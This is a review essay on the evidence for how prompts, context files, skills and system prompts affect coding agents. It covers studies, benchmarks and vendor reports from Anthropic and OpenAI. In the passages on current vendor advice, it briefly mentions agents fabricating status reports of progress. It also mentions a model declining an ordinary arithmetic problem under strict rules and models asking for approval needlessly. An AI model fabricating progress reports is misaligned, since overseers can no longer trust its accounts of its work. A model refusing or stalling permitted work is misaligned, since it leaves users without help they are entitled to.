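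Other appeals are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, a method called EmotionPrompt added emotional appeals to prompts, such as telling the model that the answer was important to the user's career. Around the same time, a social media post suggested that models give better answers when offered a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with offers of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, and with a refusal to tip. Varying the amount was sensible, because if promising a tip improved a model's answers, promising a larger one should improve them more. But these models are so far behind current agents that their response to a tip is a poor guide to how an agent would respond now.

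Newer evidence on tone in programming comes from Chilcher's *What an Effective AI Coding Prompt Actually Looks Like*, which draws on more than 212,000 runs of Claude models in four programming languages. Encouragement helped and high-pressure urgency backfired. With that many runs, even a trivial difference can be detectable, so these effects may be too small to matter. In tests by Jadhav and colleagues, urgency made little difference to GPT-4.1 mini.

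In Chilcher's original set of 1,458 Python runs, no prompt consistently beat an empty one, and prompts with more instructions tended to produce worse code. Chilcher concludes that restating good practice makes the output worse, but the correlation doesn't show whether the extra words or particular pieces of advice were responsible. The effect of some advice also depended on the language, with step-by-step reasoning instructions helping in Go and C# but hurting in Python.

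The evidence for expert personas looks weaker on inspection. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) asked a model to answer exam questions as various experts, and experts in the right field did better than experts in the wrong one. This doesn't show that "you are a physicist" works better than no persona, because the model may just be playing a historian who is bad at physics. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that expert personas could help on the questions they were tailored to but reduced performance overall. It also found that accuracy rose with the persona's level of education, from high school to college to graduate level, as expected if the model were playing a role.

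A persona can also lead a model to take a worse approach to a programmer's request, as the professor persona did in the study by Narula and colleagues. Anthropic claims only that roles focus Claude's behaviour and tone.

### When a generic phrase changes behaviour

A sentence about the model's role can change its behaviour substantially. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, which Willison quotes, recommends telling the model that it owns the codebase and that the design is up to it. In Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without this sentence and in about 75% of runs with it. The sentence contains no technical information, but it gives the model permission to change code that an agent would otherwise have good reason to leave alone because it belongs to other people.

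A general request for quality can also have drawbacks. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs in stages, so that each new requirement forced them to extend their own earlier code. The ordinary prompt told an agent only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software its program needed. Adding guidance about code quality cut the initial share of redundant or duplicated code by up to about a third. However, the code then deteriorated at the same rate as with the ordinary prompt, each stage cost 12.1% more on average, and correctness, as measured by tests, fell by 2.3 points. The agents seem to have shifted effort toward tidiness, which the prompt had asked for.

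A phrase can also change how cautious a model is, and whether that helps depends on the task. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers they had to find in a set of documents, sometimes padded with irrelevant ones. Of two revised prompts, the one that also specified what to return when the evidence was missing gave lower accuracy with every model, probably because it encouraged models to give that reply even when the answer was there. An earlier prompt had asked for the code "NO-RES" in cases of doubt, and many of Llama 2's errors with that prompt were "NO-RES" replies. When the documents contain the answer, declining to give one is always an error, so caution can only lower scores on this kind of test.

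*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested the opposite situation by asking models to write rubrics, or marking schemes, for tasks that nobody could properly complete with the evidence provided. The researchers then added a general instruction, marked as important, to make sure the rubric rewarded faithful handling of the evidence. The instruction gave no hint that the tasks were impossible.

| Model | Flawed rubrics without the line | Flawed rubrics with the line |
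|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 45 | 16 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 of 45 | 22 of 45 |

All three models improved, and their combined failure rate fell from 48% to 36%, which still left more than a third of the rubrics flawed. Only Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the three tests. Still, this is the best sign among these experiments that a general reminder can help. The line may have worked because it is less generic than "make no mistakes". It names a standard, faithfulness to the evidence, that a model writing a rubric might otherwise leave out.

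A request for practical advice can make a model less cautious, even if the request doesn't mention caution. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), four models answered practical questions that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, and only one of 200 answers maintained proper caution about whether the evidence showed cause and effect. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it excludes one scenario that they classified in hindsight as asking for a judgement instead of advice. But if a request for advice can suppress warnings this thoroughly, a model's hedging is poor evidence of what it knows, and a phrase that restores the warnings may not make its answers more accurate.

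### Instructions that name a check

"Do better" can work when it follows a first attempt. Willison (2025) explains that a model treats each prompt as a new problem, with the earlier conversation attached. "Write better code" therefore asks the model to improve code it has been given. This differs from writing the code in the first place because the model has something specific to examine. In the first prompt, the same words would have no earlier code to refer to.

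An instruction can also set up this second look in advance. According to the *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026), Anthropic recommends telling the model to set up a way to check its work at regular intervals and to have separate agents compare the result with the specification. Separate agents help because a model reviewing its own work may just justify what it already did.

Luu's experiment only partly supports this advice. Agents in the "audit" condition were told to review their code after writing it, and 152 of 160 did so. Nearly all of them reported a problem and changed something. At extra-high effort this condition had the best pass rate of all 30, but at medium effort it fell below the average, and it raised costs substantially. Overall it did about as well as the default. Most agents reviewed the code in the same context where they wrote it, and often repeated the original mistake.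 The 42 runs that used an independent agent did worse than the rest, though agents may have used one mainly when the work was already going badly.

A clock can check the 30-second limit on the order export whatever the agent believes about its code, but an audit depends on the same understanding that produced the code. The agent with the palindrome could run a real test, but the test was useless because the agent had chosen the input itself. A programmer who knew Zstd could have prevented the error by supplying one asymmetric example with the correct output.

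Replacing "make no mistakes" with a list of mistakes to avoid is not enough either. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) told GPT-4o to write questions for interviews about software requirements while avoiding 14 mistakes that interviewers make. On average, about 84% of the questions avoided a given mistake, but only one of the 30 questions avoided all 14. If the mistakes occurred independently, about three would have. The researchers didn't compare these questions with ones written without the list, so the list may have prevented many errors or none. GPT-4o is also an old model.

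## Instruction files for coding agents

An agent opens a skill only when it judges the file relevant, but it reads a project's context file on every task. An unnecessary line in a context file can therefore add to the cost of every task, even unrelated ones. More than 60,000 open-source projects have a context file. Claude Code and similar tools include a command that makes the agent write one.

### The ETH Zurich study

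*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents solve real programming tasks. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, ran four models, each in its developer's coding tool: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in OpenAI's Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

The researchers took 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of real issues in well-known Python projects. None of those projects had a context file, so they collected another 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. These files averaged 641 words. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a model-generated one. It also attempted each of the 138 new tasks once with the developers' file. The researchers used hidden tests to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

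| Tasks and context file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% |
| SWE-bench, model's file | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% |
| New tasks, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| New tasks, model's file | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| New tasks, developers' file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 3 points on SWE-bench and 4 on the new tasks, so most of the differences could be due to chance. On average, the files written by models lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and about 2 points on the new tasks, while the files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about a fifth of the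 time. Their true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six.

The developers' files outperformed the models' files by about 4 points (p = 0.038), but this difference would not remain significant after correcting for the study's four comparisons. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that context files generally reduce success rates. They have since dropped that claim, which the current figures don't support.

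The effect on cost is much clearer. Files written by models raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and files written by developers raised it by about 19%. After reading the files, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. The added cost seems to come mainly from this extra work, since longer instruction files did not cost noticeably more than shorter ones.

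The lack of improvement did not come from agents ignoring their context files. They used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

### Other studies of context files

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that context files made an agent faster. The researchers had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from 10 projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, median running time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell 17%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The researchers did not measure correctness, but they inspected 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

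This is compatible with the ETH result, partly because the two studies measured different things. Output is a small part of the text an agent processes, and Lulla and colleagues found no significant change in total tokens. Their tasks were also smaller, with at most 100 changed lines, and they chose context files that described the project's structure and conventions. On a small task, that description might save the agent more work than the file's other instructions add.

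That explanation is untested, and one ETH result counts against it. Agents with a context file did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps, although most of the files included an overview of the project. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the context file and reread it, even though the text was already in its prompt.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models on tasks from three Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment used only 15 tasks for Claude and 17 for GPT-5.5, and Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

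Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found that the agents had usually lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. A line in an instruction file about the project's layout or style would not have fixed that mistake.

Generic rules seem to help even less. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), publicly shared rule files left the pass rate at about 50% but made the code more than a third longer.

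### Informing, repeating and adding work

A line in a context file can inform an agent, by telling it something it would not otherwise have known, or restrict it, by ruling out something it might otherwise have done. Many lines do both. For example, Microsoft suggests telling agents to update certain generated files through the generator and never by hand. This rules out manual edits, but it also tells the agent that a generator exists. If the line only banned editing the files, the agent would have to find another way to update them.

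A line in an instruction file can also repeat what the agent would have found anyway, or require extra work. An average over whole files combines all these effects, so it helps to predict the effect of each line separately.

The context file for opshin, a specialised compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by waiting. The warning should save time without improving the code, and Khatri's results fit that. With the file, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only five tasks, and these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 showed no such saving.

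Four of the 12 developer-written files in the ETH study list the project's directories and describe each one. An agent can usually get this information with a few commands, so the list should add a little reading and leave success unchanged. Consistent with this prediction, overviews did not speed up the search. But when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, the model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7%. How much an overview adds can therefore depend on how well the project is already documented.

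The note-organizer skill requires the agent to add a changelog entry after filing a note, with the time, the type of operation and a description in Chinese. This should add an edit without improving the note, although the entry may be useful to whoever reads the log. Nobody has measured the effect of this instruction, but in a similar test, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from the models' files. This cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in success.

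In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) more directly compared informing with repeating. They collected rules that developers had added to skills, including note-organizer, and wrote 300 requests that each required one of these rules. They then gave 16 fairly small open-weight models versions of the skill from before and after the developers revised it.

When the added rule named a command or file that the old version had not mentioned, compliance rose by 51 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the old version had already mentioned it, compliance rose by only 8 points, partly because it was already at 61% and had less room to improve. In a smaller test with four of the models, adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect on compliance. This is some evidence against the idea that every added line does harm, although an agent can follow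 a rule and still fail to solve its task.

Wang and colleagues also had agents carry out tasks with the old and new versions of the skills. Human judges, who did not know which version an agent had used, rated the final result correct about 10 percentage points more often with the new one. This gain is larger than any average change in the ETH study, but every task was chosen because it needed the added rule. If a rule helps by 10 points on only one task in twenty, it raises the overall success rate by half a point, which is too small for a study of 138 tasks to detect.

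### Skills for specialised work

Instructions should help more in fields where models know less, and the results in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fit this. The study tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skills that people had selected for the tasks. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know many of the standard procedures.

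These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical skill, because the organisers rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. They also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, since agents often solved tasks with added instructions that they had failed without them.

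Standard-length skills raised the pass rate the most, by 21.5 points. Compact skills raised it by 19.0 points, detailed skills by 14.5, and comprehensive documentation by only 0.7. Length alone may not explain the difference, because the longer skills may have accompanied tasks that were harder to help with.

Agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues found that some skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, while others replaced a better approach or sent the agent to a solver program it couldn't debug. In these cases the prescribed method was the problem, as it is when an agent is ordered to use batches but the database needs an index. Similarly, in Luu's test, agents that read a popular Rust testing skill early did worse than those that ignored it.

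Asking agents to write their own skills before starting lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. Some agents never found the files they had written, some spent so much effort on writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed advice that was stated confidently but wrong. A model that writes its own instructions has no inside knowledge of the project to add, which may also explain why model-written context files had so little effect in the ETH study.

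### The case for detail

The best argument for long prompts is that short prompts leave more decisions to the agent. UW PLSE points out that if a program gets longer while its prompt stays the same length, the agent must be making more of the decisions. Some of those decisions will matter to the user.

The more requirements an agent has to guess, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong, just as it is more likely to break at least one instruction when it has more to follow. Suppose a program involves 20 independent choices that the user cares about, whether or not the prompt mentions them. If an agent that isn't told the requirements makes each choice the way the user wants 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. If stating the requirements raises the rate for each choice to 98%, it gets all 20 right 67% of the time.

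In a post, UW PLSE divides a long prompt into core requirements, background and implementation details. Background helps with decisions nobody foresaw, because an agent that knows a feature's purpose can guess better. UW PLSE warns that people who trim a prompt may remove requirements and background along with the unimportant details.

The author's example is a prompt for software that finds subtitles in videos. The software must handle text that appears one character at a time, which it currently mistakes for a series of different subtitles. The prompt explains that a later frame may now contain much more text than an earlier one, but not the reverse. It then asks the agent to examine the intermediate steps and decide which need changing. The prompt is long, but most of it gives the agent information, and it leaves much of the solution to the agent.

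The ETH study offers some evidence that this kind of detail helps. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench task descriptions in a standard format that included steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. Without a context file, the rewritten descriptions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote them had seen the correct solutions, and although it was instructed not to reveal them, some of the gain may come from hints it included. The gains are still several times larger than the average effect of the developers' context files.

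Microsoft's August 2026 advice is to keep only what an agent cannot infer. It also recommends giving a capable model a common task, watching where it fails, adding the smallest instruction that prevents a repeated failure, and testing that instruction on a different task. Rules for one part of a project should go in a file that applies only to that part, and developers should delete a workaround once they fix the problem that required it.

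This advice is more compatible with the case for long prompts than it first appears, because UW PLSE's engineering guide describes a single job, while Microsoft is writing about files that accompany every job. Microsoft also warns that each line competes for the model's attention. The evidence for this warning is weaker, since Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and the agents' success.

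*SkillsBench* and UW PLSE differ on implementation details. Agents did worse on 13 tasks in *SkillsBench*, which suggests more caution about prescribing a method than UW PLSE advises, at least when whoever wrote the instructions has not checked that the method suits the task.

### Conventions that hidden tests miss

Developers often write context files to make agents follow a project's conventions, which hidden tests rarely check. Django, a web framework, requires contributors to use a particular command when testing for true or false values. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's repair that passed every test but used a different command. SWE-bench counts the repair as a complete success, although a Django maintainer might send it back.

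Dang and colleagues turned 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects into automatic checks, then ran four models in two agent programs on 500 tasks. The agents solved between 75% and 94% of the tasks, depending on the model and program, but broke 43% of the rules that applied. They were told where to find the guidelines and asked to read them, but tried to in only 29% of runs.

Putting the rules in a local file raised compliance by about 9 points on average, while the share of tasks solved fell by less than one point. The gain depended heavily on the kind of rule, as these results from one agent program show.

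| Rules about | Compliance with a link to the guidelines | Compliance with the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Release notes and descriptions of changes | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| Tests | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| Language style | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Disclosing the use of AI | 15.3% | 26.6% |

An agent can pick up a project's style from the surrounding code, so written style rules are mostly redundant. Commit rules are much harder to guess. Django requires an issue number in each commit message, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. *ZORO* (2026), which tests a tool for making agents follow rules, reports a similar pattern. Without the tool, agents followed 59% of rules about how to write code but only 35% of rules about how to carry out the work.

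*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a feature to Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. The agent wrote tests and updated the documentation, and its code passed all 171 checks, but it did not add the changelog entry that Jinja requires. Across 121 tasks, giving agents a set of norms extracted from each project raised compliance with such contribution requirements by 32% to 45%, relative to agents without them. Success on the functional tests also rose, by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the model, but these gains were not statistically significant.

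## What happened when developers cut their system prompts

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported what happened when they removed instructions from their prompts, although neither published its data. A change to Claude Code's system prompt affects everyone who uses the tool, rather than a single project as a context file does. Companies that sell agents can also run more tests than most researchers can.

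### Anthropic's word limits

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added two word limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The first limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps in which it reads a file, runs a command or uses another tool). The second limited its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic withdrew both limits four days later.

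According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added the limits because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. It had tested them for several weeks and seen no decline. While investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

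Most of the complaints are weak evidence about the effect of the word limits, because they began in early March. Anthropic traced the earlier problems to a lower default effort setting and a bug that kept deleting the model's previous reasoning. It fixed both by 10 April, before it introduced the limits.

Word limits don't rule out any repair to a program, so if they caused the drop, they did so through interference. An agent can use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and decide what to try next. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limits may have cut some of its thinking too.

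The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its number of tasks or say whether "3%" means three percentage points. It also says the limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, which it does not describe. It reports a drop in only one of the several evaluations it looked at, which makes a chance result more likely, although finding the same drop in two models makes chance less likely.

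A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in a 500-task evaluation, and the developer runs the evaluation once with each prompt. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a real three-point loss could easily show up as no loss. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the prompt, and releases risky changes gradually.

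### The 80% cut

By July, Anthropic had removed more than 80% of the prompt for its newest models, with what it calls "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Anthropic gives the rule about comments as an example of what changed:

- **Before:** "default to writing no comments", keep any comment to one short line, and don't create planning or analysis documents unless the user asks for them.
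- **After:** write code that reads like the code around it, and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

Anthropic knew the old rule was sometimes wrong, but accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new rule still restricts the model, but what it requires depends on the project. It suits both a project with many comments and one with almost none, provided the model can identify which kind it is working on.

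Anthropic made the cut partly because instructions conflicted. In transcripts of its employees' sessions, it found single requests that combined conflicting instructions from the system prompt, the skills and the user, such as to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

The system prompt also had internal problems. *Arbiter* (2026) divided an earlier version into 56 blocks and found 21 places where instructions interfered with one another. It checked for direct contradictions, unclear priorities and duplicated rules. *Imperative Interference* (2026) points out that this analysis examined only the prompt's text, not the model's behavior.

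Another reason was that some rules, such as the one to verify every change to a user interface, were right only nine times in ten. Wu told Willison that the new wording includes an explanation of why testing the server alone is usually not enough, and an instruction to run the app after larger changes. Wu was not satisfied with this version either, because it doesn't define a large change and small changes may need testing too.

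The third reason was that the model's own ideas were more inventive than the examples. Anthropic now tries to design tools so that their use is clear without examples. For instance, the status field in its to-do list tool accepts only "pending", "in progress" and "completed", so the model can infer most of what it would learn from an example. Outside experiments only partly support the third reason. In some, examples made outputs more alike, but in others they had little effect on originality.

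### What "no measurable loss" means

If scores stay the same after a deletion, the model did not need the deleted rules on those tests, but the rules were not necessarily harmful. Some deletions may have helped while others hurt by about the same amount. If the strong version of the claim about instructions were true, removing so many of them should have raised the score, and Anthropic reports no such gain.

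Anthropic also moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Instructions on code review and verification went into skills, and instructions on using tools went into the tools' descriptions. *Imperative Interference* classified only 22 of the 56 blocks in the earlier version of the prompt as removable without breaking tool use or security rules. Anthropic therefore probably had to move or rewrite a good deal of text to reach the 80% cut, unless those 22 blocks were much longer than the rest.

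Coding evaluations may also fail to measure the behaviour that a deleted rule controlled, just as hidden tests don't check whether code follows a project's conventions. Deleting the rule about comments could make the code harder to read without changing the score.

Wu told Willison that the team starts with tests of whether Claude fully solves a well-defined task, because that is what users most directly want. The team is adding tests for behaviour that annoys people, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. The tests do not yet cover everything, and Wu said the team is not completely confident in its changes to the prompt.

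Anthropic shortened the system prompt only for its most capable models. Older models still get the full prompt, so the company evidently thinks they need at least some of the rules.

### OpenAI's advice on outcomes

OpenAI's recent guides also favour shorter prompts. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. For a customer service agent, the prompt should define success as making the decision from the company's policy and the customer's account, and completing any permitted action before replying. It should not list the order in which to inspect records or how to compare them.

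OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says older prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the same detail can "narrow the model's search space". An agent told to fix the order export with batches, for example, may miss that the database needs an index. OpenAI would still state the 30-second limit and the ban on changing the columns, since it wants prompts to include success criteria, constraints and stopping rules. It reserves words such as "always" and "never" for requirements that hold in every case.

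The advice for GPT-5.5 comes without measurements, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives some. In a sample of the company's own tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts changed the results as follows:

| Measure | Change with leaner prompts |
|---|---|
| Evaluation score | up by roughly 10–15% |
| Total tokens | down by 41–66% |
| Cost | down by 33–67% |

Unlike Anthropic's unchanged score, a higher score after a deletion is evidence that something in the longer prompts was harmful. But OpenAI does not say how many runs it sampled, how it chose them or what the original prompts contained. It calls the ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It's also unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A 10% gain would raise a score of 60 to 66 if it's relative, or to 70 if it's in points.

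The figures also don't show that constraints hurt performance. The advice covers repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions, any of which could have hurt it instead. The gain is much larger than the average effects the ETH Zurich study found for context files, perhaps because OpenAI's original prompts were unusually cluttered.

Shortening the system prompt saves some tokens even if the agent does exactly the same work, because the agent's software normally sends the prompt to the model again at every step. A 10,000-token prompt therefore adds 500,000 tokens to a run of 50 steps.

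OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. This would show which removals changed the results, a breakdown missing from OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI also recommends keeping examples and style guidance that meet a product requirement or correct a measured weakness.

Two of its warnings resemble Anthropic's experience. Repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 ask for approval before taking safe actions the user expects. "Be concise" can make its answers too short, because the model is already more concise than GPT-5.5. An instruction that corrected one model's habit can therefore overcorrect the next model.

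### Instructions that the companies still add

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives developers a long list of instructions to add, but does not repeat the figures for lean prompts. In late November 2026, it covered GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 but not yet GPT-6.2. GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than earlier models, so OpenAI suggests telling it to keep going until the job is done. It also tests small changes more thoroughly than necessary, so OpenAI suggests telling it not to write tests for minor, easily reversed changes.

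OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier OpenAI models and can be more sensitive to what it reads in skills and files such as AGENTS.md. An unclear or conflicting line in a skill may make it stop working early. The company strongly recommends checking these files, and suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the line whenever a skill causes it to pause.

Anthropic's advice is similarly mixed. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this one and can lower the quality of its work. But it also recommends telling the model to check every claim of progress against tool results. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It matters a great deal to someone who relies on those reports, but a test of only the finished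 code might show no benefit.

An old instruction can also lead to weaker answers without making the model itself worse at the task. For example, some prompts ask a model to write out its internal reasoning as part of the answer. With Claude Fable 5, this can trigger a safeguard against people extracting that reasoning, and the request may then go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

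### Why the balance may shift as models improve

A rule that is right 90% of the time can help one model and hurt another. Suppose two models always follow the rule, so both choose correctly 90% of the time. Without it, the weaker model would choose correctly 75% of the time and the stronger one 97%. Deleting the rule would then lower the weaker model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and raise the stronger model's by 7. The stronger model would improve because its own judgment is more accurate than the rule, not because the rule had interfered with its work.

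The calculation assumes that both models always follow instructions, but better models tend to follow them more closely. A weaker model may sometimes ignore a bad rule and so avoid part of the harm. OpenAI's remarks about GPT-6 Astra suggest that this now happens less often. But a model that follows instructions reliably also needs shorter ones. Anthropic says that one short request for brevity works as well on Fable 5 as a list of every wordy habit to avoid.

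A model with better judgement still needs to be told facts it has no way to find, for example that a customer's accounting software depends on the columns of the order export. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, Shihipar calls Fable the first model whose work is limited mainly by the user's ability to clear up what it doesn't know. If that is right, facts and goals should make up more of a good prompt as rules about method become less useful.

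The best prompt length doesn't necessarily fall steadily as models improve. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, that prompts grew as models got better at understanding them, and that they are now getting shorter again.

### The same prompt on different models

The companies changed their prompts and their models together, so we can't tell from their reports what effect each change had. A better test is to give the same prompts to several models, as Khan did with school arithmetic. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved when given only the question, when asked to think step by step, and when given strict rules against using common sense.

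| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 |
| Strict rules | 93 | 97 | 97 |

The older models solved seven and nine more problems with the strict rules than with the bare question, but the rules made no difference on GPT-5. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 again solved the same share with either prompt, 94.00%. The rules did worse only than the request to think step by step. The strict prompt also asked for step-by-step working, so its other lines seem to have cancelled the benefit of that request.

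One of GPT-5's errors shows how this can happen. In the problem, a lemonade stand sold 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 had been told not to use common sense, so it decided that "the same price" might mean Monday's total takings and declined to answer.

The pattern fits the idea that stronger models need fewer rules, but GPT-5 had little room to improve on 97%. At least one of GPT-4o's gains is also doubtful. One problem listed the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with a rule that doesn't fit those numbers. Without the strict rules, GPT-4o answered 17, which correctly continues the printed sequence, but Khan's answer key listed 18.

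Deleting rules can also hurt a weaker model more. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested a method that has a model check its planned tool calls against a list of criteria before running them. Removing the rules about which tool to choose lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.158, but GPT-4o's by only 0.012, which could be chance. Removing the rules about how to write a call lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.146 and GPT-4o's by 0.058. GPT-4o could apparently choose a tool without being given rules for it, but it still needed to be told the exact form of the call.

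A model may need to be fairly capable to benefit from examples or a detailed structure in its prompt, and more capable still to do without them. *Beyond Poetry* (2026) tested five models on writing maqamat, a classical form of Arabic literature. Examples helped GPT-4o the most, raising its score by 0.54, and hardly affected the newer GPT-5.4 mini. The weaker open-weight models became less reliable when the prompt had examples or a detailed structure.

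Wang and colleagues found no such trend for rules about a particular project. They compared older and newer models from the same families on requests that needed a rule developers had added to a skill. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in how much the rule raised compliance. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 4.5, any difference was probably under about 6 points, while the rule raised compliance by more than 40 points. Most of these rules named a command or file that the skill had not mentioned before, and newer models are no better at guessing such details.

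By contrast, deleting rules from skills lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points in each of eight small open-weight models. Even deleting a duplicate rule lowered it by about 12 points, although this estimate is based on only 27 rules. OpenAI's advice to state each instruction once may therefore suit its own models better than small ones.

The strongest agent may have gained less from the added rules in finishing tasks correctly. With the newer skills, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 81% of tasks, up from 62%, but its success rate on the 36 tasks where a program could check the final result only went from 67% to 69%. Devstral Small, a much smaller coding model, rose from 39% to 63% on the same check. With so few tasks, though, Sonnet's true change could be anywhere from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 25.

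Studies of an agent's whole harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and runs its steps, suggest a similar conclusion. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without solving significantly more tasks.

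*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared elaborate harnesses for machine learning projects with a single session of an agent that had only a few tools. The elaborate harnesses gave strong models no advantage. One of them did better with Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in that comparison, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither study varied the prompt alone, so their finding that extra machinery often adds little may not apply to extra instructions.

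Even a strong model can benefit from an added procedure. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a Codex-based agent with two nearly identical prompts, one of which added a short procedure called stop-and-report. The procedure raised average scores in all four tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes. Results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, hardly changed. The procedure also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for which OpenAI recommends leaner prompts. But the procedure made the agent use more tokens, so the gain may have come partly from extra computation rather than better use of what the agent already knew.

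## Sensitivity, specificity and consistency in agent reliability

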